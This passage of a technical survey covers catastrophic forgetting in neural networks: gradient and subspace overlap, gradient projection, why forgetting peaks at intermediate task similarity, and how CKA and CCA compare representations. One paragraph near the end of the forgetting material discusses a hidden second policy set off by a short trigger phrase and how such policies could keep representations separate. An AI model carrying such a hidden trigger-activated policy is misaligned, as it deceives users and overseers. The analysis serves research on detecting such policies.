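Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, tested the formula's prediction of δ itself, computing it from the weights after task A and the data for task B before any training on B. On tasks made from handwritten digits and small photographs, the cosine between the predicted and actual changes in the outputs was above 0.99. In large pretrained image models, where they froze the network and trained only a linear output layer, the prediction was exact up to rounding error, as expected, because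 such a model is linear in the weights that change. Just one to six patterns of change across the outputs contained 50–90% of the energy of the forgetting.

That concentration affects how well old tasks can be protected. In a test where the network learned pairs of digits in turn and had to choose among all ten digits at the end, accuracy on earlier pairs fell by 99.6 points without protection and by 99.5 with EWC. Penalizing changes along only the ten most vulnerable output patterns of each old task reduced the fall to 11.3 points. EWC protects weights one by one, which did not protect the combinations of outputs that the new task would change.

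The relation between angle and forgetting can even appear to reverse. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, fitted the formula 1.93 sin²θ₁ − 0.07 to forgetting under LoRA, which predicts the most forgetting when the subspaces are at right angles. On synthetic tasks built to have chosen angles, the formula's predictions correlated with forgetting at 0.994. On tasks made from photographs, however, forgetting fell as the angle grew, with a correlation of −0.51. Steele attributes this to differences in task difficulty and reports the expected positive correlation in six of seven layers when each is analyzed separately.

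The fit can't be a general law. If two tasks used only w₂ and needed opposite values of it, the angle would be zero and the predicted forgetting slightly negative, but learning the second task would raise the loss on the first from 0 to 2. In Steele's derivation, the first-order harm vanishes at right angles; the increase in forgetting with angle comes from the fitted data. The angle leaves out the residual, which better explains the mixed results. Tasks that differ more may have larger angles and also more left to learn.

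### Projecting updates away from an old task

Gradient projection turns the overlap measure into a training method. Before each step on task B, it removes the part of the gradient that lies in task A's subspace:

g_B → g_B − V_AV_Aᵀg_B.

In the linear approximation, a step leaves task A's outputs unchanged if it is orthogonal to the gradients of those outputs. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) therefore projects each step to be orthogonal to the output gradients of stored examples. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) uses loss gradients instead, and changes the step only when the new task's gradient has a negative dot product with an old task's gradient, so it keeps steps that would help the old task. Doan and colleagues point out that in a GEM variant that always projects, a well-learned task contributes little to the protected directions, because its errors are small and so are its loss gradients.

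In the three-weight network, projection after learning task A allows only w₃ to change, and training on B ends at (1, 1, 1). In the agreeing case, this solves both tasks. In the conflicting case, the loss on A stays at 0, but the loss on B falls no lower than 2, which is the amount by which the loss on A would have risen without projection.

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, proves that in linear models some loss is unavoidable when two tasks share a direction and need different values along it. In one simulation, ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 13.94, while projection kept the old task intact but left the same loss on the new one. A compromise between the tasks can lower the total loss. When Störk varied the amount of overlap, the best shared solution had half the total loss of fully favoring either task. The same happens in the three-weight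 network, where learning both tasks together leaves a total loss of 1 instead of 2.

Projection also reduced forgetting in language models, but by very different amounts. Störk trained GPT-2 with LoRA on news, film reviews, encyclopedia articles and tweets, in that order. In single runs, projection lowered the average rise in loss on earlier domains from 0.64 to 0.50 after 200 steps per domain, and from 1.21 to 1.14 after 400. In another single run, on a model with a billion weights and four similar domains, projection reduced forgetting from 0.26 to 0.03, but the average loss over all domains rose slightly, from 3.99 to 4.02, because protecting the old domains made the new ones harder to learn.

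A more selective rule worked better than blocking whole subspaces. Störk estimated the loss gradient for each earlier domain from a few thousand stored tokens, and changed a training step only if it would raise the loss on one of those domains. The table shows averages over three runs on Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million weights.

| Method | Final loss | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.625 | 0.324 |
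| Projection away from every earlier domain | 3.617 | 0.319 |
| Sign test against one earlier domain per step | 3.605 | 0.300 |
| Sign test against all earlier domains | 3.536 | 0.206 |

Testing against every domain cut forgetting by 36% and gave the best final loss. Projection made almost no difference, probably because all English text shares much low-level structure. The subspaces of layer inputs overlapped substantially between domains, whether or not the domains required conflicting outputs. Störk also estimated a lower limit of 0.005 on the loss due to true incompatibility between the domains. Observed forgetting was 0.16 to 0.40, so Störk concluded that at least 97% of it was avoidable in principle. Most of the interference therefore came from how training moved the weights rather than from a contradiction between the tasks.

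How far the weights move also matters. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same sequence of domains produced forgetting of only 0.003, and all the methods performed about equally. A measure computed before training from the tasks alone can't account for this effect.

### Rare tasks in larger and smaller language models

Larger networks can reduce interference without any projection. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied whether language models could learn a task that appeared only rarely in their training text. They trained OLMo models, whose training code and data are openly available, from scratch. In the main artificial task, 100 tokens had a hidden ranking, and each example contained two of them and a label that depended on which ranked higher.

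In the runs used to measure gradients, the researchers inserted 100 task examples every 100 batches, with only ordinary text in between. At each step they computed the task's gradient from all 10,000 possible examples and compared it with the gradient from the ordinary text. They compared only the first-layer units with the largest gradients, because the first layer had the greatest causal effect on the model's answers to the task.

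In the model with 20 million weights, the cosine between the gradients for ordinary text and the task averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. In the model with 1 billion weights, it averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02, so the two gradients were nearly at right angles. When the batch contained task examples, the cosine for the whole batch was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the largest model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in one with 300 million weights. In the smallest model, it fluctuated widely even then.

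The first-order formula implies that a step on ordinary text slightly improves the task when the cosine between their gradients is positive. Huang and colleagues nevertheless treat any nonzero cosine as interference. The small model's average of +0.10 shows that its gradients overlap more, but not that the overlap is harmful. The evidence of harm comes from performance. Larger models kept more of what they had learned between insertions. When the researchers grouped the same total number of task examples into larger, less frequent batches, the final task loss was higher, so the gaps themselves did harm.

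To explain the effect of size, Huang and colleagues analyzed a linear network that learns 32 regression tasks through one shared layer. They proved that the length of the common tasks' combined gradient is at most 2√(λ₁δ), where δ is the part of those tasks the layer has not yet captured and λ₁ is the strength of their most important feature. A wider layer can capture the common tasks more fully, so their gradient shrinks and stops overwriting the rare task. A narrow layer retains a rare feature only if the feature's frequency times its strength exceeds the same product for the weakest common feature the layer retains.

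This is the residual from Doan's formula in another form, since tasks the network has already learned stop moving the weights. The 32 tasks need separate features and never require opposite values of the same weight, so they compete for capacity. The theory concerns the length of the gradient, whereas the cosine measured in the OLMo models discards length. Those measurements agree with the prediction that larger models have less interference, but they don't directly test the proposed reason.

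### When the gradients themselves change

The forgetting formula assumes that output gradients stay fixed, and in most networks they don't. For example, a network with two weights in sequence, y = v·w·x, has the output gradient (wx, vx), with the entry for v first. At v = 0 and w = 1, the gradient lies entirely along v. If training then moves v to 1, the gradient becomes (x, x), which is 45 degrees from its original direction. A subspace computed before training would contain only the v direction, so changes to w would seem harmless, but after training they would alter the output as much as equal changes to v.

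Doan and colleagues found signs of this. On a benchmark of small photographs, the kernel stopped changing after the first task. A version of OGD that stores each old task's strongest gradient directions forgot the least of the methods they tested, losing 5.4 points. A-GEM, a faster relative of GEM that recomputes gradients from stored examples, lost 31.4. On rotated digits, the kernel kept changing, and A-GEM did slightly better, losing 9.9 points compared with 11.7 for the OGD version. Stored gradients seem to work well only while they remain up to date, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways too. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that store an estimate of the old task's curvature, because the estimate becomes less accurate as the weights change.

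Störk measured how quickly the approximation deteriorates. In shallow networks, forgetting predicted from the initial curvature correlated with actual forgetting at 0.93 to 0.95 for moderate learning rates. In deeper networks, the correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging the curvature of task A's loss along the straight line between the weights before and after training on task B raised it to 1.00 at every depth tested. But this correction requires the weights from after training on B, so it can only account for forgetting that has already happened.

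## Why forgetting is often worst for tasks of intermediate similarity

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that image classifiers forgot the most when the new task was moderately similar to the old one, not when the two had nothing in common, as one might expect. Doan and colleagues claim that high overlap implies high forgetting, which suggests that the most similar tasks should cause the most forgetting. In a linear model with one example per task, forgetting can either peak at intermediate similarity or rise steadily with similarity, depending on whether the two tasks require the same answer.

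### One example per task

Let the network's output be f(x) = w · x, with all weights starting at zero. Task A has a single input u_A with target 1, and task B has a single input u_B with target y. Both inputs are vectors of length 1, and the cosine between them is c.

Learning task A moves the weights to w = u_A. The output on task B's input is then c, which leaves an error of y − c to correct. Gradient descent on B can move the weights only along u_B, so it ends at

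w = u_A + (y − c)u_B.

The output on task A has now moved by c(y − c), and the loss on A is

L_A = ½c²(y − c)².

In the NTK forgetting formula for one example per task, the factor c is the part of any change on B that carries over to A, and y − c is the residual, or what is left to learn on B. If both tasks have the target 1, greater similarity increases the carry-over but leaves less to learn. The loss on A is therefore zero for unrelated inputs, where nothing carries over, and for identical inputs, where nothing is left to learn. It peaks at 1/32 when c = ½. If B's target is −1 instead, both factors grow in magnitude with similarity, and the loss rises steadily to 2.

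| Cosine c | Subspace overlap c² | Loss on A, same answer (y = 1) | Loss on A, opposite answer (y = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.018 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The claim that more alignment means more forgetting is therefore right for tasks that require opposite answers. When the answers agree, forgetting peaks at intermediate alignment, and it is also milder. The loss on A is ½ before any training, so an agreeing task undoes at most a sixteenth of what the network learned, while an opposing task can raise the loss to four times that of an untrained network.

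### Where image classifiers forget

Ramasesh and colleagues used two kinds of task sequence. The first split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each, for example airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer in the first task and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks in the second. Each task had its own output layer on top of shared layers. The second sequence used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. The network classified images by group in both tasks, but the classes within each group changed. For instance, "aquatic mammals" were dolphins in the first task and whales in the second. Both tasks used the same output layer, and the network was not given the task's identity.

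The researchers used CKA, a similarity score, to compare each layer's activity on the same images before and after the network learned the second task. In three types of network, the early layers changed little and the later ones changed a lot. Two interventions support the conclusion that forgetting happens mainly in the later layers. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. Resetting the last layers to their weights from before the second task restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the first layers did.

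Much of the information needed for the first task survived. In one ResNet, accuracy on that task fell from 77.1% to 59.2%, but a new linear classifier trained on the network's internal activity reached 75.9%. A classifier trained on the activity of an untrained network reached 42.0%. After forgetting, the classifier trained on the ResNet's activity relied more on the early layers than before.

Both EWC and replay, which mixes stored examples of the old task into training on the new one, reduced the changes in later layers. But a network can retain the old task even when its layers change. Ramasesh and colleagues also built a case in which the two tasks' features were at right angles, and the predictions on the first task stayed the same even though the final weights changed considerably.

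### The puzzle of animals and objects

Two further experiments gave results that seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to tell deer from dogs, and then either cats from horses or planes from cars. It forgot less of the first task when the second was also about animals. In the other, a network learned to tell deer, dogs, ships and trucks apart, and then cats from horses. It forgot the animals more than the vehicles.

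Ramasesh and colleagues explain the difference by what the first task required the network to represent. A network trained only to separate deer from dogs hasn't had to learn to distinguish planes from animals, so planes and cars also overlap with the first task, though somewhat less than other animals do. A network trained to separate animals from vehicles represents them differently, so learning new animals barely affects the vehicle classes. The pattern held across network types except in VGG, where trucks behaved like animals. A similarity score computed from the pictures alone would be the same in both experiments, so it would not show the reversal.

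To make the argument precise, the researchers analyzed a network whose features stay frozen after the first task, so that only the final weights θ continue to learn. Its output is f(x) = Σ θ_μ g_μ(x), where each g_μ is one feature. They proved that a training step on task B, with learning rate η, changes the output on an input x from task A by at most

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖∂L/∂f‖.

Here Θ(x) lists the dot products between the features of x and those of each example in task B, and ∂L/∂f lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs on those examples. For squared loss, these slopes are the residuals. Like Doan and colleagues' bound, this expression multiplies overlap by residual, so overlap is necessary for forgetting but not sufficient. With separate output layers, the change is also proportional to the dot product of the two layers' weights, so tasks could share every feature without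 interfering if those weights were at right angles.

One experiment changed the overlap without changing the two tasks. While training the network on the first two-class task, the researchers added a third class, "other", made of pictures from CIFAR-10 classes that belonged to neither task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from the ones it was classifying, and it forgot less of the first task when it was trained on the second.

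They then took a network trained with the "other" class and varied similarity by blending each image of a new task with one from the old task, λx⁽²⁾ + (1 − λ)x⁽¹⁾, and blending the labels in the same proportion. At λ = 0 the second task is the old task, and at λ = 1 it is entirely new. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of λ. This supports the mechanism, but the design favors low forgetting at both ends, because the network has nothing left to learn at λ = 0 and the "other" class keeps overlap low at λ = 1. Blended images, such as an equal mix of a cat and a truck, also differ from ordinary images, so the curve may not show where ordinary pairs of tasks would fall.

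In a test on CIFAR-100 that avoided blending, the researchers trained a network on six groups, then replaced the members of two of them, medium and small mammals. Of the four unchanged groups, the network forgot large carnivores more than electrical devices, food containers or vehicles. Possums and raccoons presumably share more features with bears and leopards than with clocks, but they need a different label. In the one-example model, similar inputs with different answers cause the most forgetting.

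### Similar features and similar readouts

The similarity of two tasks' inputs and the similarity of their answers can vary independently. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, separate feature similarity from readout similarity, where the readout is the final step that turns features into an output. Sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into "up to 4" and "above 4" could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout. (The paper cites Ramasesh and colleagues for the view that layers near the input are more responsible for forgetting, which reverses their finding.)

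Lee and colleagues used artificial tasks to control similarity exactly. A fixed network, the teacher, supplies the correct answers for random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Switching to another teacher gives the student a new task, and the cosine between the teachers' weights sets the feature similarity. In the smallest version, each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, plus separate output weights for each task. The student could therefore have learned both tasks perfectly, but it still forgot the first, and forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. With identical features, the error on the first task rose quickly after the switch but then fell back. With unrelated features, performance on the first task held steady for a while and then declined somewhat.

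In much wider networks, Lee and colleagues varied both kinds of similarity and found that the worst combination depended on when they measured:

- Just after the switch, forgetting was faster when the readouts were more similar.
- The maximum forgetting at any time was lowest for unrelated features with identical readouts, and highest in a narrow band where the combined similarity was high but not complete.
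- Long-term forgetting was lowest for identical tasks and highest at more moderate combined similarity.

Switching between two nearly identical tasks can cause a large but temporary drop in performance, so a test soon after the switch would rank task pairs differently from a test at the end of training.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived a formula for linear networks in which both tasks share one set of output weights. In this model, a few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the correct outputs. The feature correlation ρ_a measures how similarly the two tasks turn these variables into inputs, and the readout correlation ρ_b measures how similarly they turn them into outputs. If an untrained network has an error of 1, the error on the first task after learning the second is

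F = ρ_a²(1 − 2ρ_aρ_b + ρ_a²).

The one-example model gives the same expression, apart from the factor of ½ in the loss, if y is randomly 1 or −1 with an average of ρ_b. When the features are identical, F = 2(1 − ρ_b), which is 0 for identical readouts and 2 for unrelated ones. So even if the readouts are merely unrelated rather than opposed, the network ends up worse on the first task than before it learned anything.

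Setting the formula's slope to zero shows that forgetting peaks between ρ_a = 0 and ρ_a = 1 only if the readout correlation, ρ_b, is above 2√2/3, or about 0.94. For any lower ρ_b, forgetting increases with feature similarity over the whole range. Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a nonlinear network that learned a modified version of the permuted-digits task. Scrambling the input pixels left retention high, but changing how the hidden variables determined the output pushed both retention and transfer below the level of an untrained network.

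Lee and colleagues did not find the same worst case, probably because their student had separate output weights for each task. It could compute different outputs from the same features, so tasks that needed different readouts conflicted less. A language model has a single output layer, so in this respect it is more like Hiratani's network.

Reducing the overlap between two tasks can help or hurt. Hiratani considered a network that keeps a random fraction α of its inputs active for each task, which multiplies the effective feature similarity by α. If the features are identical and the readout correlation is ½, switching off half the inputs raises transfer from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the error on the old task from 1 to 0.19. If the readouts are identical too, the two tasks are the same, and switching off half the inputs lowers transfer from 1 to 0.75 and raises the error on the old task from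 0 to 0.06.

The effect of similarity also depends on spare capacity. In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) analyzed linear regression on two tasks, the second of which was a randomly rotated version of the first, much like scrambling the pixels of an image. When the model had far more weights than it needed, intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting. When it had barely enough weights to fit its examples, forgetting fell steadily as similarity increased, so the most damaging tasks were unrelated ones, which are harmless in a network with plenty of spare capacity. They confirmed the pattern in neural networks on permutation tasks. However, Ramasesh and colleagues saw almost no effect of width when they varied the number of weights in their image classifiers about tenfold, although all of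 those networks were large enough to fit their training images perfectly.

### Reusing old units or activating idle ones

A student with a spare unit could learn the second task without disturbing the first, so its forgetting needs an explanation. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) tracked each unit of the two-unit student. After the first task, one unit closely matched the first teacher and the other was almost inactive. The student could then learn the second task by changing the unit it had already used, activating the other, or both.

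For unrelated teachers, the student mostly activated the idle unit and left the old one nearly unchanged. For identical teachers, it kept using the old unit, which already had the right weights. For teachers of intermediate similarity, it moved the old unit partway toward the new task, which damaged performance on the first task, and made up the difference with the idle unit. Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity because, as the tasks become more similar, the old unit moves faster after the switch, but completely reusing it would do less damage.

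The same researchers tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, by blending two tasks as Ramasesh and colleagues had done. They rated each unit's importance by switching it off and measuring how much the error increased. One or two units accounted for most of the performance on the first task, and these units generally mattered more to the second task when the tasks were more similar. Forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity, so it did not rise steadily with the overlap in important units.

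EWC and replay, two common remedies for forgetting, changed the curve differently. With a strong enough penalty, EWC made the student activate the idle unit almost regardless of similarity, and the differences between task pairs nearly disappeared. Replaying examples from the first teacher worked far better than EWC for unrelated or identical tasks. But even with constant replay, intermediate tasks remained the hardest, and EWC did better on some of them. For intermediate tasks, resetting the student to random weights and training it on both tasks together gave better results on both than continuing from its existing weights. The student had enough units for both tasks, so the difficulty came from the starting weights, and adding capacity would not necessarily have removed it.

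### Forecasts that include the wanted outputs

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, derived a forecast of forgetting from the two tasks' inputs and labels. Order parameters, a term from physics, are a few numbers that summarize the behavior of a large system. In a simplified version of their theory for very wide networks with one shared output layer, the error on the first task after learning the second is

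F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

The relevant-feature similarity γ_RF measures how much the tasks' rules depend on features that both tasks' inputs contain. The rule similarity γ_rule measures how much the rules agree about those features. Their difference is the conflict between the tasks, which is small when the tasks rely on different features or when they rely on the same features in the same way.

For the one-example model, γ_RF = (c² + c⁴)/2 and γ_rule = yc³. For y = 1 or −1, this gives F = c²(y − c)², which is twice the loss derived above. Shan and colleagues also define γ_feature, the overlap of the inputs regardless of their labels, which here equals the subspace overlap, c².

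To vary the three numbers separately, the researchers built tasks from CIFAR-100 images. They labeled some images 1 or −1 and others, the distractors, 0. Two tasks could share distractors, share nonzero-labeled images, or share nonzero-labeled images with the labels reversed. Forgetting closely followed the conflict and did not depend on γ_feature. The conflict also predicted forgetting in standard sequences made by scrambling or splitting four image collections, and it explained why deeper networks forgot less after one new task. But predicting forgetting this way requires labeled examples of both tasks, and the simplified theory assumes that the hidden layers hardly change during learning.

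Even when every pair of tasks had low conflict, forgetting over a long sequence depended on how similar the tasks were. It accumulated slowly if the tasks were dissimilar, but rose quickly and then leveled off if they were similar.

When each task has its own output layer, learning a new task can harm performance on that task instead of the old one. Shan and colleagues studied networks that change their hidden weights as little as possible, and varied the load, which is the number of examples per task divided by the number of hidden units. Below a load of 1, the network can fit the new examples by adjusting only the new output layer, so it forgets nothing. Just above 1, it has to change the hidden weights, but the changes don't affect the old output layer. Performance on the old task stays the same, while on the new task the network fits the training examples but fails on others. The network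 learns the new task properly, and forgets part of the old one, only above a critical load of 1/γ_sim², where γ_sim combines the similarity of the tasks' inputs and rules. This critical load is about 1.4 for a similarity of 0.84 and 3.7 for 0.52. For dissimilar tasks, testing only the old task could therefore show no interference even when the network fails completely on the new one.

### Tests in people and in reinforcement learning

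Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave the same learning problem to 305 people and to small linear networks. Each learner memorized where six imaginary plants belonged on a ring in summer and in winter. The winter location was always a fixed angle from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise. The learners then memorized locations for six new plants, for which the angle was the same as before, 30° different (the "Near" group) or 180° different (the "Far" group), depending on the group. Finally, the researchers retested the learners on the original plants.

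Networks in the Near group applied the new angle to the old plants, while those in the Far group went back to the old angle. People showed the same tendency less strongly. Their probability of using the new rule on the old plants was 0.08 to 0.31 higher in the Near group than in the Far group (95% confidence interval). Of the 80 people in the Near group, 38 were better described by the new rule and 42 by the old one. Interference was thus greatest at intermediate similarity, but the curve has only three points, and at one of them the rule stayed the same, so there was no different rule to interfere.

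Although the Far tasks differed by 180°, their output patterns were orthogonal overall. The networks had to produce the coordinates of both the summer and the winter location, and only the winter half was reversed, so agreement in summer cancelled opposition in winter. In this sense the tasks were unrelated rather than opposed, and it is opposed tasks that should do the most harm when the inputs are alike.

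Holton and colleagues also measured the angle between the subspaces in which the hidden layer represented the two sets of plants. It was 90° in the Far group and 0° in the other two groups, whose rule either stayed the same or shifted by 30°. The subspaces overlapped completely in both of those groups, but only the networks whose rule shifted by 30° lost the old rule. Overlap also depended on the size of the initial weights. In the Near group, networks with small initial weights had an angle of about 0.5° and always used the new rule on the old plants. Those with large initial weights had an angle of about 75° and used the new rule on the old plants with a probability of only 0.20, but they transferred less to the new task and were worse at applying a rule to a plant whose winter location they had never seen.

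Agreement between rules does not always help. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (Menghi, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 54 people judged whether a seed would grow. On each trial, a cue told them whether to base the judgment on the seed's water and sunlight or on its position on the screen. Participants whose two judgments followed the same rule were correct on 60.4% of training trials, compared with 66.6% for those whose judgments followed different rules. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a later test. Because the two tasks alternated throughout, this was interference during learning rather than forgetting.

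Networks trained on a similar problem suggest that the effect depends on how much the inputs overlap. When the two tasks had separate inputs, the same-rule and different-rule networks learned equally fast. When the inputs partly overlapped, the same-rule networks learned more slowly than the different-rule networks, as people did, and when the inputs were identical, they learned much faster. The one-example model does not predict the slower learning, perhaps because it has no distracting features. In the human experiment, both sets of features appeared on every trial, and participants had to ignore one set.

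In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) found no such peak in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Graham trained agents to find short routes through a network of paths, altered the paths, trained the agents again and tested them on the original layout. Across 100 trials at each of three path network sizes, similarity had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. In the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was higher at the extremes of similarity than in the middle, but there were few examples at the extremes and results varied widely. The agents stored their estimates in a table with one entry per location and action instead of using a neural network. They therefore had no hidden features to share or separate, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against the explanation based on representations. It also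 counted any change in route length as forgetting, even an improvement.

### What a forecast of harm needs besides overlap

No single similarity score can predict harm without information about the tasks' target outputs. In the one-example model, a cosine of 0.95 between the inputs gives a loss on task A of 0.001 if the target outputs agree and 1.7 if they are opposite. As in the three-weight network, overlap scores that ignore the target outputs are the same in both cases. Averaging input and output similarity into one score would not solve the problem either, because the two have different effects in Hiratani's formula. High feature similarity with low readout similarity is severely damaging, while the reverse is almost harmless.

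A hidden second policy could easily fall into the damaging combination of similar inputs and different outputs. If its trigger is a short phrase in a long text, the inputs with and without it are nearly identical, but the wanted outputs may be completely different. A network that could not tell these inputs apart internally would lose much of its ordinary behavior when it learned the second policy. The experiments with the "other" class and the Far group suggest that a network can avoid this conflict by learning to represent the two kinds of input separately. Low overlap in a finished model could therefore mean that the two policies never competed, or that they competed early in training until the network separated them.

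## What centered kernel alignment and canonical correlation compute

A network may avoid a conflict between two tasks by representing their inputs differently, and one way to look for this is to measure how similar two representations are. The usual measures are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Both start from a data matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit, so each entry is one unit's activity on one input. A second matrix, Y, contains the activity of another layer or another network. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty such measures and defines them all for representations of the same inputs. The rows of Y must therefore correspond to the same inputs as the rows of X, but the number of columns can differ.

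### Linear CKA

The first step is to center the data by subtracting each unit's average activity from its column. Next, for each pair of inputs, multiply their activities unit by unit and add up the products. The results form the table K = XXᵀ, in which a large positive entry means that the layer responds to two inputs in similar ways. The same steps applied to Y give a table L = YYᵀ. Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, is the cosine between the two tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

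CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The norms are Frobenius norms, so ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The entries of XᵀY are proportional to the covariances between units of X and units of Y, so CKA is 0 only if no unit in one representation correlates with any unit in the other. CKA is 1 if the tables K and L are proportional.

A case with two units and four inputs is small enough to check by hand. In X, the two units have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Y is the same except that the first unit is ten times as active.

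| Input | Activity in X | Activity in Y | Similarity to input 1 in X | Similarity to input 1 in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | 2 | 101 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (10, −1) | 0 | 99 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−10, 1) | 0 | −99 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−10, −1) | −2 | −101 |

Inputs 1 and 2 have a similarity of zero in X, but in Y input 1 is almost as similar to input 2 as to itself, because the first unit contributes much more to the similarity than the second. Applied to the full tables, the formula gives 1,616/√(32 · 160,016), or about 0.71.

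CKA is too high when there are few inputs. If two layers of p units each have unrelated random activity, their score on n inputs is about p/(n + p), so 1,000 units per layer and 1,000 inputs give about ½ instead of 0. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased version that removes this inflation.

### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

CCA finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units whose correlation across the inputs, ρ₁, is as high as possible. It then finds a second pair, with correlation ρ₂, and continues until no such sums remain in the smaller representation. Each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same representation. Researchers usually report the average of the ρ_i or of their squares.

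The ρ_i are the cosines of principal angles, as in the comparison of gradient subspaces, but those subspaces consisted of directions in weight space. Here, each subspace contains every pattern across the n inputs that a weighted sum of one layer's units can produce. In the four-input example, a weighted sum of Y's units can reproduce either unit of X by giving the first unit a tenth of the weight. Both correlations are therefore 1, and the representations count as identical under CCA.

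Morcos, Raghu and Bengio noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing after a network's performance had stopped improving, which suggested that some of the directions CCA compares are noise. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), they proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a weighted average of the canonical correlations ρ_i, Σα_iρ_i / Σα_i. The weight α_i measures how much of X's activity the i-th canonical direction accounts for. It is the sum of the absolute dot products between that direction's pattern across the inputs and the activity of each unit in X. Since the weights measure only X's activity, swapping X and Y can change the score.

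Orthogonal Procrustes distance asks how close X can get to Y by rotation alone. Klabunde and colleagues give it as

d = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*),

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use the squared distance after centering both matrices and scaling them to length 1, so that it lies between 0 and 2, with 0 for a perfect match.

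### Which differences each score ignores

| Score | Rotating X | Multiplying all of X by one number | Any invertible linear map of X | Result for X and Y above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | can change it | 0.71 |
| CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect | 1 |
| PWCCA, weighted by X | can change it | no effect | can change it | 1 |
| Procrustes, squared, after scaling | no effect | no effect | can change it | 0.45 |

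Rotations here include reflections and reorderings of the units. We have no reason to expect the same unit to have the same function in two networks that start from different random weights, so a score that compares them must at least not depend on the order of the units.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity score should stay the same when a layer's activity is stretched more in some directions than in others. CCA scores do, and one argument for this is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map by adjusting its weights, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that stretching affects training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which activity varies most. They also prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a score unaffected by invertible linear maps is the same for any two full-rank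 representations, because weighted sums of the units can produce any pattern across the inputs. CCA therefore needs many more than 4,000 inputs to be informative about a layer with 4,000 units.

CKA has the opposite weakness. It can give a low score to two layers that carry the same information. Suppose a third representation, Z, is X with its second unit multiplied by ten. CCA between Y and Z is 1, but CKA is 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicated features have a similar effect. A hundred identical copies of a unit contribute as much to the table K as one unit that is ten times as active, so CKA partly reflects how many units represent each feature.

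Even ignoring rotations and reflections can hide the damage that learning one task does to another. In the three-weight network, we can treat the products w₁x₁, w₂x₂ and w₃x₃ as the activities of three units, which the output adds up. On task A's inputs, the activities are (a₁, a₂, 0) after the network learns A and (a₁, −a₂, 0) after it then learns the conflicting task B. This change is a reflection, so CKA and CCA are both 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, yet the loss on A has risen from 0 to 2. A new readout could repair the damage by reversing the sign of the second activity, but the network's actual readout still adds the activities.

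### Turning two tasks into two representations

CKA and CCA compare two representations of the same inputs, but two tasks in one network usually have different inputs. If one task is translating sentences and the other is recognizing objects in photographs, nothing determines which sentence to pair with which photograph. The CKA between the two tasks is therefore undefined until someone specifies the pairing.

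The result depends on how the inputs of the two tasks are paired, even when that pairing is arbitrary. In the agreeing case of the three-weight network, after it has learned both tasks, the activities are (a₁, a₂, 0) on task A and (0, b₂, b₃) on task B. If we pair the inputs at random, CKA is 0 apart from sampling error. If we pair them so that b₂ always equals a₂, CKA is ½, although the network and the tasks are the same.

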